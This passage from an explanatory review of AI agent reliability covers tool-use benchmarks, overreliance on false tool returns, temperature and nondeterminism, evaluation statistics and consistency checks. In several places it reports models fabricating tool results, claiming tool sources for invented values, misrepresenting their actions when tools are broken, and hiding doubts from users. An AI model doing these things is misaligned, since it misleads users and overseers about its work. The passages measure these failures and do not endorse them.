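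GPT-4o-mini skipped tools far more often than GPT-4.1-mini but was much less likely to invent a result when it did. By the judge's count, it fabricated a result in 29 of its 120 runs without a tool call, compared with 28 of 30 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Much of the fabrication came from the harness. It did not stop the model's output after a tool call, and if the model went on to write a final answer, the harness accepted that answer without running the call, as with Gemini 2.0 Flash earlier. Commercial models wrote a call and an answer in the same output in 462 of their 469 runs where no call was executed. Changing how models make calls can therefore change the fabrication rate. Qwen2.5 14B made calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-call format.

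The simulated tools do not seem to be the cause of the fabrication. In a separate test, four OpenAI models attempted 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a code runner. Fabrication rates were similar, at 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

Soni found that glm-4-9b made no working calls on tasks that needed a tool, yet sometimes named a tool as the source of plausible-looking values. A harness can detect this kind of error because it keeps its own record of the calls it ran, but a reader can't reliably detect it from the wording of the answer.

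A tool can also be unavailable or return only an error. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks where the tools were disabled or returned error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. In a test with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classed responses as deceptive if they misrepresented what the model had done or reasoned. The rate was 11% for gpt-5-thinking and 61% for o3. In a similar test in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention a missing search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI. Training can evidently make such misreporting much less common.

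### Returns that the model ignores or embellishes

Soni's benchmark, ToolFailBench, measures how models use what a tool returns. It has 1,000 single-question tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a made-up value that differs from what the model is likely to remember. A model that answers with the remembered value has not used the tool's result. The other 250 are control tasks, which the model should answer without calling a tool, even though the same tools are available.

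The benchmark defines four kinds of failure:

- **Tool-Skip:** the model makes no valid call on a task that needs one.
- **Result-Ignore:** the model calls the tool but does not use the data it returns.
- **Output-Fabrication:** the model calls the tool but adds invented details, such as a filing date that is not in the return.
- **Unnecessary-Tool-Use:** the model calls a tool on a control task.

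A rule-based program and two language models labeled each response, and the majority label counted. The table shows results for 8 of the 19 models. The first four columns are percentages of the tasks that needed a tool, and the last is a percentage of the control tasks.

| Model | Correct use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Invented details | Unnecessary call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
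| Qwen3.6 27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

On tasks that needed a tool, every model except Llama 3.1 8B failed most often by not calling it. Most models used the results they got. The 17 models outside the Llama family ignored the result in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B ignored it in about 38% of the tasks where it made a call. Both Llama models also called tools on most control tasks, so a high rate of tool calls did not indicate good tool use.

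Models ignored tool results more often in some fields than in others. The median rate among the 17 models was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, based only on the rule-based labels, which can miss a correct value when it is worded differently. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and company valuations may compete with the values the tools return.

ToolFailBench counts an answer as correct when it copies what the tool returned, even though the returned values are false. A program that copied every return would therefore get a perfect score on the tasks that need a tool. The same program would be wrong every time in the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, where the returned value is also false but copying it counts as an error.

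Three models appear in both studies. In ToolFailBench, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each used the tool's output correctly in 92% of the tasks where they made a call, and Gemma 4 31B did so in 97%. When Yang and colleagues planted plausible false answers in search results, GPT-5.4-mini repeated them in 72% of runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 61% and Gemma 4 31B in 66%. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but a high score for using tool output correctly is not evidence that a model can recognize when that output is wrong.

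### Returns that are wrong

The problem of tools that fail without an error message is not new. An earlier paper, *Tools Fail* (2024), planted silent errors in tool outputs, as Gurram notes. Yang and colleagues extended this approach to 14 models and three kinds of tool:

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 questions about current and historical facts. A language model rewrote the search results to support a false answer and removed the true one. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible false answer was the former chancellor Olaf Scholz.
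- **A sub-agent**, meaning a second model to which the agent hands part of the work. Agents had to summarize three documents, using short summaries from the sub-agent. One of the main claims in each summary was false. For example, the summary of a famous paper on the Transformer, a neural network based on a mechanism called attention, said that it used convolution instead.
- **A code runner.** Agents solved 300 arithmetic problems, and the researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor r = 1 + p/100, with p between 1 and 100. In half of the problems, they also reversed the sign. A correct output of 200 might become 250, 160 or −250.

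The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contained the false information, counting only runs where that information reached the agent. The override rate is the same measure for questions the model can answer without the tool, defined as those it got right in at least two of three unaided attempts. The averages for plausible errors, in percent, were:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
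|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code runner | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The override rates are the clearest evidence of overreliance, because the models could have answered correctly without the tools. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without a tool, but several named Albert II after reading altered search results. The four GPT models in the main test solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but gave the tool's false output on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve.

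No model resisted all three kinds of error. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 4.9% of the false code outputs but 67.7% of the false search answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest adoption rate in search, at 41.1%.

Agents were better at rejecting obvious errors. Averaged over the models, they adopted 12.6% of search answers that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. They adopted 36.9% of invented names and absurd numbers. In the arithmetic tasks, they adopted 56.3% of wrong results with the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. The overall adoption rate of 35.5% therefore depends partly on how many obvious errors the researchers included.

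They also ran a smaller search test with four stronger models, using 90 questions and one run per condition:

| Model | Correct without search (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

These models did better than the main group's average, but they still gave the false answer in about half of the runs where they saw it. The margins of error are wide, and Claude Sonnet 5's override rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 55%. One correct answer was also enough here to count a model as able to answer unaided, so some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

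When a task needed two tools and both gave false returns, models got most answers wrong. Six models attempted 54 problems that required a literary fact, a number from a supplied table and a calculation. They solved 98.4% when search and the code runner gave correct returns, and 19.8% when both gave plausible false ones. With a sub-agent in place of search, the same change reduced accuracy from 98.8% to 26.2%.

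### Doubts that do not reach the user

Agents often made more tool calls when a tool returned false results, especially with the code runner, which suggests that they had detected a problem. The models' step-by-step reasoning provides more direct evidence. Qwen3 30B, in its reasoning mode, gave a false code output as its answer in 355 runs. Its reasoning included doubts about the output in 312 of those runs and mentioned the correct value in 259, but none of its final answers included a warning to the user. The larger Qwen3 235B gave a false code output as its answer in 173 runs. Its reasoning included doubts about the output in 166 of them, and 12 of the answers included a warning.

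These counts may include minor complaints, because the researchers also counted remarks about rounding or formatting. The two GPT models they examined questioned tool results much less often, but OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may leave such doubts out.

Across the search and code tests, 4.2% of the answers that repeated false information contained a warning. Muse Glimmer 30B warned users in about half of its search answers of this kind, and excluding it lowers the overall figure to 1.5%.

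The instructions may explain part of the problem with code. The agents were told to use the code runner, so some may have reported its output even when their own calculation disagreed. In another version of the test, Yang and colleagues gave six models no tool and put the false number in the user's message instead. The rate at which the models adopted it fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The same change made almost no difference for search or the sub-agent, perhaps because the models could recalculate a number but had no similar way to check a fact.

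### Attempts to reduce overreliance

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The instructions were to compare returns with the model's own knowledge, to verify conflicting returns through more tool calls, or to report conflicts to the user. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of correct answers when the returns were correct, and the second is the adoption rate when they were false.

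| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Sub-agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Code runner | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

The instruction to compare had the largest effect in search and the sub-agent task, but it made answers less accurate when the returns were correct. In search, nearly all of this loss came from Qwen3 30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5% correct, while the other five models hardly changed. On matched questions, the instruction lowered the rate at which Qwen3 30B adopted false answers by 8.3 percentage points. Even if every avoided false answer became a correct one, this gain on false returns would outweigh the 19.2-point loss on correct returns only if more than about 70% of returns were false.

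The instruction to verify did not measurably reduce accuracy, although extra calls take time and money. Its benefit varied widely. With the code runner, it lowered adoption by 29 points for GPT-5.4-nano and had no clear effect on Gemma 4 31B. Verification may help more in practice than it did in this experiment. A second search could not reveal the true answer, because the researchers had removed it from all the results. With the code runner, though, an agent could have exposed the fault by running a sum whose answer it already knew.

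Labels on the search results had a modest effect. When each result carried a "low" reliability label and the prompt told the model to consider it, average adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With a "high" label, it was 74.9%, close to the unlabeled rate. Naming Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source lowered adoption by 3 to 4 points. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels had no reliable effect. The researchers labeled only false results, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy a model would lose from a "low" label on a correct result.

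They also retrained three models in four ways. Two methods had the models imitate successful runs, either with correct returns only or with added examples of resisting false ones. Preference training (DPO) showed the model pairs of responses to the same false return and favored the one that resisted it. Reinforcement learning (GRPO) rewarded correct answers whether the returns were true or false. The table gives the change in percentage points, first in accuracy with correct returns and then in adoption of false ones:

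| Method | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, correct returns only | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Imitation, with resistance examples | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| Preference training | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, and in two of them the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The training sets were small, with 327 pairs for preference training and 452 questions for reinforcement learning, so larger ones might work better. The imitation examples came from Qwen3 30B, which may help explain why training on them harmed GPT-OSS 20B.

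A final method, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity. Simple classifiers using this activity could tell true code outputs from false ones almost perfectly, even in models that went on to accept both. The researchers measured the average difference in activity between the two cases and added it while the model generated its answer. Adding a small amount made Qwen3 30B adopt fewer false outputs and give more right answers, with no loss of accuracy when the code output was correct. In GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B, adoption fell but accuracy did not improve to match, because the models often rejected a false value without finding the right one. Adding the largest amount made all three models less accurate, even when the code output was correct.

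### When relying on a tool is reasonable

A high adoption rate can be reasonable when agents have little other information. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents they never saw, but they could request a reading report from a sub-agent. They got 40.3% right with no report and 99.2% right with a correct one. When the report supported a wrong option, they chose that option 94.7% of the time. If they had ignored all reports, they would have lost most of their right answers.

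Ideally, an agent would rely on a tool mainly when its own answer is likely to be wrong. The models in the search test did this to some extent. The average adoption and override rates imply that they repeated the false answer on roughly 80% of the questions they could not answer on their own and 56% of those they could.

Whether using the tool is better than relying on memory depends on how often its returns are false. Let M be the accuracy from memory, A the accuracy with correct returns and B the accuracy with false ones. If a share q of the returns is false, the tool gives better results on average when:

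(1 − q) × A + q × B > M, or q < (A − M) / (A − B)

The six models in the search test were right about 53% of the time from memory and 94% of the time when the search returned correct information. When it returned a planted false answer, they repeated that answer in 75% of runs, so they were right at most about 25% of the time. Search is therefore more accurate than memory as long as the share of false returns stays below a limit between 44% and 60%. This assumes that false returns are as convincing as the planted ones and equally common for easy and hard questions.

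For the code runner, the same calculation gives a limit between 14% and 35%. It is lower because the models could solve about 86% of the problems without the tool.

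## Sampling temperature and variation between runs

An agent's results vary between runs partly because of temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token. Lowering the temperature mainly makes the model repeat its most likely choice, even when that choice is wrong, so it does not necessarily reduce errors.

### What temperature does to a choice of tool

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the standard formula, the softmax function, for turning these scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is:

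pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens. A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores, and a high one shrinks them. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called "greedy decoding".

Suppose a user asks the calendar agent to move Monday's planning session to 11:00. The right tool is "update_event", because "create_event" would leave the old session in place. If each tool name is a single token, and the model gives the three names the scores below, the probabilities are:

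| Tool | Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| create_event (wrong) | 2.0 | 46.6% | 57.4% | 72.1% | 99.3% |
| update_event (right) | 1.5 | 36.3% | 34.8% | 26.5% | 0.7% |
| delete_event (wrong) | 0.0 | 17.1% | 7.8% | 1.3% | under 0.1% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the chance of a wrong call from 65% to 99%. If the top two scores were swapped, so that the right tool scored highest, the same change would cut that chance from 43% to less than 1%.

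Temperature also affects how much retrying helps. In five independent attempts, the model would have an 88% chance of picking the right tool at least once at temperature 1, but only a 3% chance at temperature 0.1.

The best temperature depends on whether the model's most likely answer is right, which varies from question to question. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) makes this point and cites earlier work in which spreading attempts evenly over a range of temperatures did better than using a single one. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* tests the idea with 1,024 attempts at each temperature, from 0 to 1.2, and counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. Any gain measured this way helps a user only if some check can identify the right attempt.

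### Why temperature 0 still gives different runs

Identical requests often produce different answers even at temperature 0, where the answers should be the same. The main reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1.

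*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how other people's requests can change a model's output. A server processes requests from several people together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which can slightly change a token's score. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues from different text.

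The calculations that produce a model's output give exactly the same result whenever the batch is the same. Thinking Machines therefore rejects the common explanation that outputs vary between runs because the many parallel parts of a graphics chip (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order.

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so the first difference between two runs isn't necessarily an error.

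With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. But this software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the fixed-order software. Making the answers identical also doesn't make them more accurate, since a mistake in one would appear in all of them.

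Hardware can also cause variation between runs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding in 12 setups with different GPU types, numbers of GPUs and batch sizes. Accuracy varied between setups, but much less when the models calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The variation was worst in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

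Agents have further sources of variation, because a live tool may return something different on each run or take longer to respond.

### Ten runs of the same coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this variation. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check whether the agent's fix works. Three models attempted every problem in two harnesses, ten times at the temperature their developers recommend and ten times at 0, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

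The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across ten runs, followed by the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run is from that average.

| Model (recommended temperature) | nano-agent, recommended | nano-agent, T = 0 | R2E-Gym, recommended | R2E-Gym, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
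| Devstral-2 (0.2) | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The standard deviation of the scores was at least as high at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature in all six cases, although ten runs are too few to show that it was higher. At temperature 0, it ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and exceeded 1.5 in three cases. Within each of the 12 sets of runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

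Lowering the temperature to 0 had sharply different effects on accuracy between models. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at 0. In the other, it lost 15 percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems, but other drawbacks of greedy decoding, such as getting stuck in repeated text, may also explain the drop. Devstral-2 showed no significant difference, but its temperature was lowered only from the recommended 0.2.

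Results on individual problems also vary much more between runs than the score for the whole benchmark does. For DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness at temperature 1, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. If every problem had been equally hard and the attempts independent, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The model evidently solved some problems nearly every time, failed others nearly every time, and had mixed results on a large group in between.

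Retrying had its largest effect at temperature 0. Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym gained 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, although greedy decoding should have produced the same attempt five times.

In the simpler harness, two DeepSWE-preview runs on the same problem typically first differed at token position 5 at temperature 1 and at position 56 at temperature 0. Even position 56 was within the first 1% of the whole record.

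A small difference between two runs can grow, because a different tool call returns different information and later steps then have less and less in common. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to change how part of the Django web framework handles numbered pages. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

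### Temperature, tool calls and factual errors

There is little direct evidence on how temperature affects tool calls. Soni ran ToolFailBench at temperature 0 and repeated it at a higher temperature for one model, QwQ-32B. The rate of correct tool use was 75.47% at temperature 0 and 75.60% at the higher setting, a difference of one task. Outputs stuck in repetition fell from 34 to 22 per 1,000 at the higher temperature, so greedy decoding at temperature 0 may have caused a few failures.

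Factual recall seems equally insensitive to temperature. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares temperatures 0 and 1 for four open models on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, and no change was statistically significant. This makes sense if a model either has a fact in its parameters or lacks it, since changing the temperature cannot add a missing fact.

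Other tasks give mixed results. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) varied the temperature from 0 to 1 on engineering problems. The success rate of ministral-3, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell from 54% to 42%, while two newer Gemma 4 models barely changed. In *TAAF* (2026), GPT-4o answered questions about records of computer activity. Its accuracy peaked at 82.5% at a temperature of 0.1, the lowest tested, then fell to 77.7% at 0.3 and partly recovered at 0.5. This uneven pattern suggests that chance explains some of the differences.

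Very high temperatures clearly harm performance. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), coding agents using Qwen3.5-9B solved none of 100 software problems at temperature 2 under the usual sampling rules, because their commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. A model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and a high temperature gives the unsuitable ones a large combined probability. A rule that keeps only tokens whose original scores are close to the best one prevented this collapse. With it, the larger Qwen3.5-27B solved 72% of problems at temperature 2, compared with none under the usual rules.

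These results support avoiding very high temperatures, but not a general rule that lower is better. Between 0 and 1, most models' performance changed little, but ministral-3 lost 12 points at the top of the range and DeepSWE-preview lost 11 to 15 at the bottom. Because temperature 0 is not a safe default, a developer who can set the temperature has to test different values, including 0, on the model and tasks in question.

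### Models with a fixed temperature

Several recent models no longer let developers choose the sampling temperature. Amazon's cloud documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* states that developers must set that model's temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. A user's table in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* indicates that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept a temperature setting, though GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning is off.

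For such models, developers cannot use temperature to make runs more alike or retries more varied. A temperature setting of 0 in older code may cause an error or, as with Claude Opus 4.7, have no effect and give no warning. Developers who run open models on their own machines can still set the temperature.

Reasoning effort, which controls how much step-by-step reasoning the model does before it answers, is often still available as a setting. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested its effect on consistency. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools, at its provider's default temperature.

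The table gives results in percent for five of the models at their highest tested effort. The last column is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 right answers.

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
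| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

Small differences between models on a single try become large when every answer in a family of questions has to be right. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on whole families. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

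For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, three extra tries raised the success rate by only 0.1 points. Nearly all its errors recurred on the same questions, so asking the same question again would seldom correct a wrong answer. Changing the question worked better. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly on all six runs.

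More reasoning raised consistency for some models. When reasoning effort went from low to high, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on whole families rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, while Gemini 4 Neon's stayed at about 86%. Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 on tasks that depend on seeing a picture correctly.

The failure rates are higher than they would be for ordinary questions because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had answered wrongly. The benchmark also leaves out tools, so it measures only the part of an agent's inconsistency that would come from the model itself.

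### How many runs show that a check helps

Variation between runs makes small improvements hard to measure. Suppose a developer tests an agent once without a check and once with it, and the score rises by 2 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, a typical value in the coding study, two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time.

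Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs each version needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gain, then:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gain, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain that is real. The table uses the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from their experiments:

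| True gain | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 points | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the median case, detecting a gain of 2 points takes nine runs of each version, or 9,000 attempts at single problems. Detecting a gain of 3 points takes four runs of each. These numbers are slightly too low in practice, because the formula assumes σ is known. A developer who estimates it from the same few runs needs one or two more.

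A run here covers all 500 problems. With only 100 problems of the same mix, scores would vary more, and detecting a 2-point gain would take about 45 runs of each version.

The mix of tasks also affects how much results vary between runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each. It succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. Over both sessions, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only the other 35 could make the total vary. The standard deviation of a session's success rate was 1.01 points, compared with 1.75 if every attempt had had the same chance of success. If two versions of the agent were each run for one such session, the difference between their success rates would have a standard deviation of 1.44 points. By the same rule as above, a check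 would have to add about 4 points for this comparison to detect its effect reliably.

A language model used as a grader adds its own variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had agents use tools to complete 258 tasks involving images, and a language model judged the results. The standard deviation was below 1.3 points both when the researchers reran the agents and when they only had the judge regrade the same records.

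A developer can avoid much of this noise by comparing the agent with and without the check on the same runs. If the check only accepts or rejects finished answers, the developer can apply it to saved answers and compare the results. If the check triggers a retry, both versions can share everything up to that point, so that only the retried tasks differ. The developer needs a larger and more varied set of tasks to find out whether the gain carries over to other tasks, because more runs or better pairing can't show this.

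Showing that an agent is reliable on one task takes more repetition than comparing averages. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan a study of whether coding agents open a relevant file of instructions. They require 60 trials without a miss before they accept that the true rate is above 95%. An agent with a rate of exactly 95% would pass that test less than 5% of the time. The test is strict, since an agent with a rate of 99% would fail it almost half the time. A perfect set of 60 can also be partly luck, so they plan to run 60 new trials to measure the rate.

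## Self-contradiction and agreement as signs of error

If an agent makes two claims that cannot both be true, at least one of them is false. A check can detect the contradiction without access to the right answer, so self-contradiction is a convenient sign of error. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

### Three kinds of self-contradiction

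An agent can contradict itself within one answer, across the turns of a conversation, or across separate runs of the same task.

A report contradicts itself if, for example, its summary gives a company's revenue as $4 million and a later table gives $5 million. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looked for such contradictions in long research reports written by nine systems. GPT-5.2 counted the contradictions in each report and converted the count into a score out of 100. The systems' average scores over 100 tasks ranged from 76.2 to 92.4. Every system lost points for contradictions, though the scores do not show how many each report contained. A consistent report can still be poorly grounded. Gemini-3-Pro Deep Research scored 88.5 for consistency but only 15.0 for whether its cited sources supported its claims.

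An agent can change a value that it got from a tool earlier in a conversation. In an example from *KC-Bench* (2026), a database returned two phone numbers for a contact, one labeled "Not in Use". Some models, such as GPT-5.1, recognized that this number had expired but used it in a tool call after the simulated user insisted. Models also contradict themselves without such pressure. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026) describes a model that attributed a search function to a particular software library in one turn and called it undefined in the next, although the code had not changed.

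*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 conversations with three requests each. A language model scored each conversation from 0 to 1 for whether the agent's claims agreed with its tool results, and the averages ranged from 0.836 to 0.924. Values that were wrong from the start also lower these scores, so the scores do not isolate values that changed. They were also a poor guide to success. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest consistency score but fulfilled only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest rate, while GLM-5.2 had the lowest score and the second-highest rate, 67.9%. GPT-5.4-mini also made the fewest tool calls, which may have given it fewer results to misstate.

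Separate runs can differ much more. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent the same cybersecurity request to Google's deep research agent ten times. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of items that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The median overlap was 0.12 for named entities, such as companies and hacker groups, and about 0.01 for cited web addresses. The experiment covers only one system and one request. Low overlap also doesn't establish contradiction, because two reports can discuss different products without either being wrong. Finding contradictions between runs requires comparing their answers to a specific question.

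### How a consistency test works

A consistency test uses disagreement between runs as a measure of uncertainty:

1. The harness sends the model the same question several times, at a temperature above zero.
2. A program groups the answers that mean the same. For free text, it can ask a second model whether each of two answers implies the other, and put them in one group if both do.
3. The program calculates the share of answers in each group.
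4. If the answers are too spread out, the agent declines to answer or passes the question to a stronger model or a person.

A common measure of the spread is entropy. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then:

H = −Σ p_c × log₂ p_c

The entropy is zero if all the answers agree, and it rises as they spread over more groups. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered a multiple-choice question with D and gave that token a probability of almost 1. Over five samples, however, it answered D, A, B, D and C. Shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.922 bits, the highest possible for five answers and four options. Five answers exceed the system's threshold of 1.343 bits if they include at least three different options, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly chose B.

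Two well-known methods treat disagreement among a model's responses as a sign of error. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) as generating several responses to one prompt and measuring how much they differ. Semantic entropy (Farquhar et al., 2024) also groups the responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" don't count as disagreement.

Later work found that these methods detect uncertainty, which is only one cause of error. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58, because models often confidently repeat popular misconceptions. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

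Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the errors a model repeats consistently from its other errors. For each wrong answer a model gave at temperature 0, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5, and they called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because a model's right answers sometimes vary a little, which gives them higher entropy than an error it always repeats.

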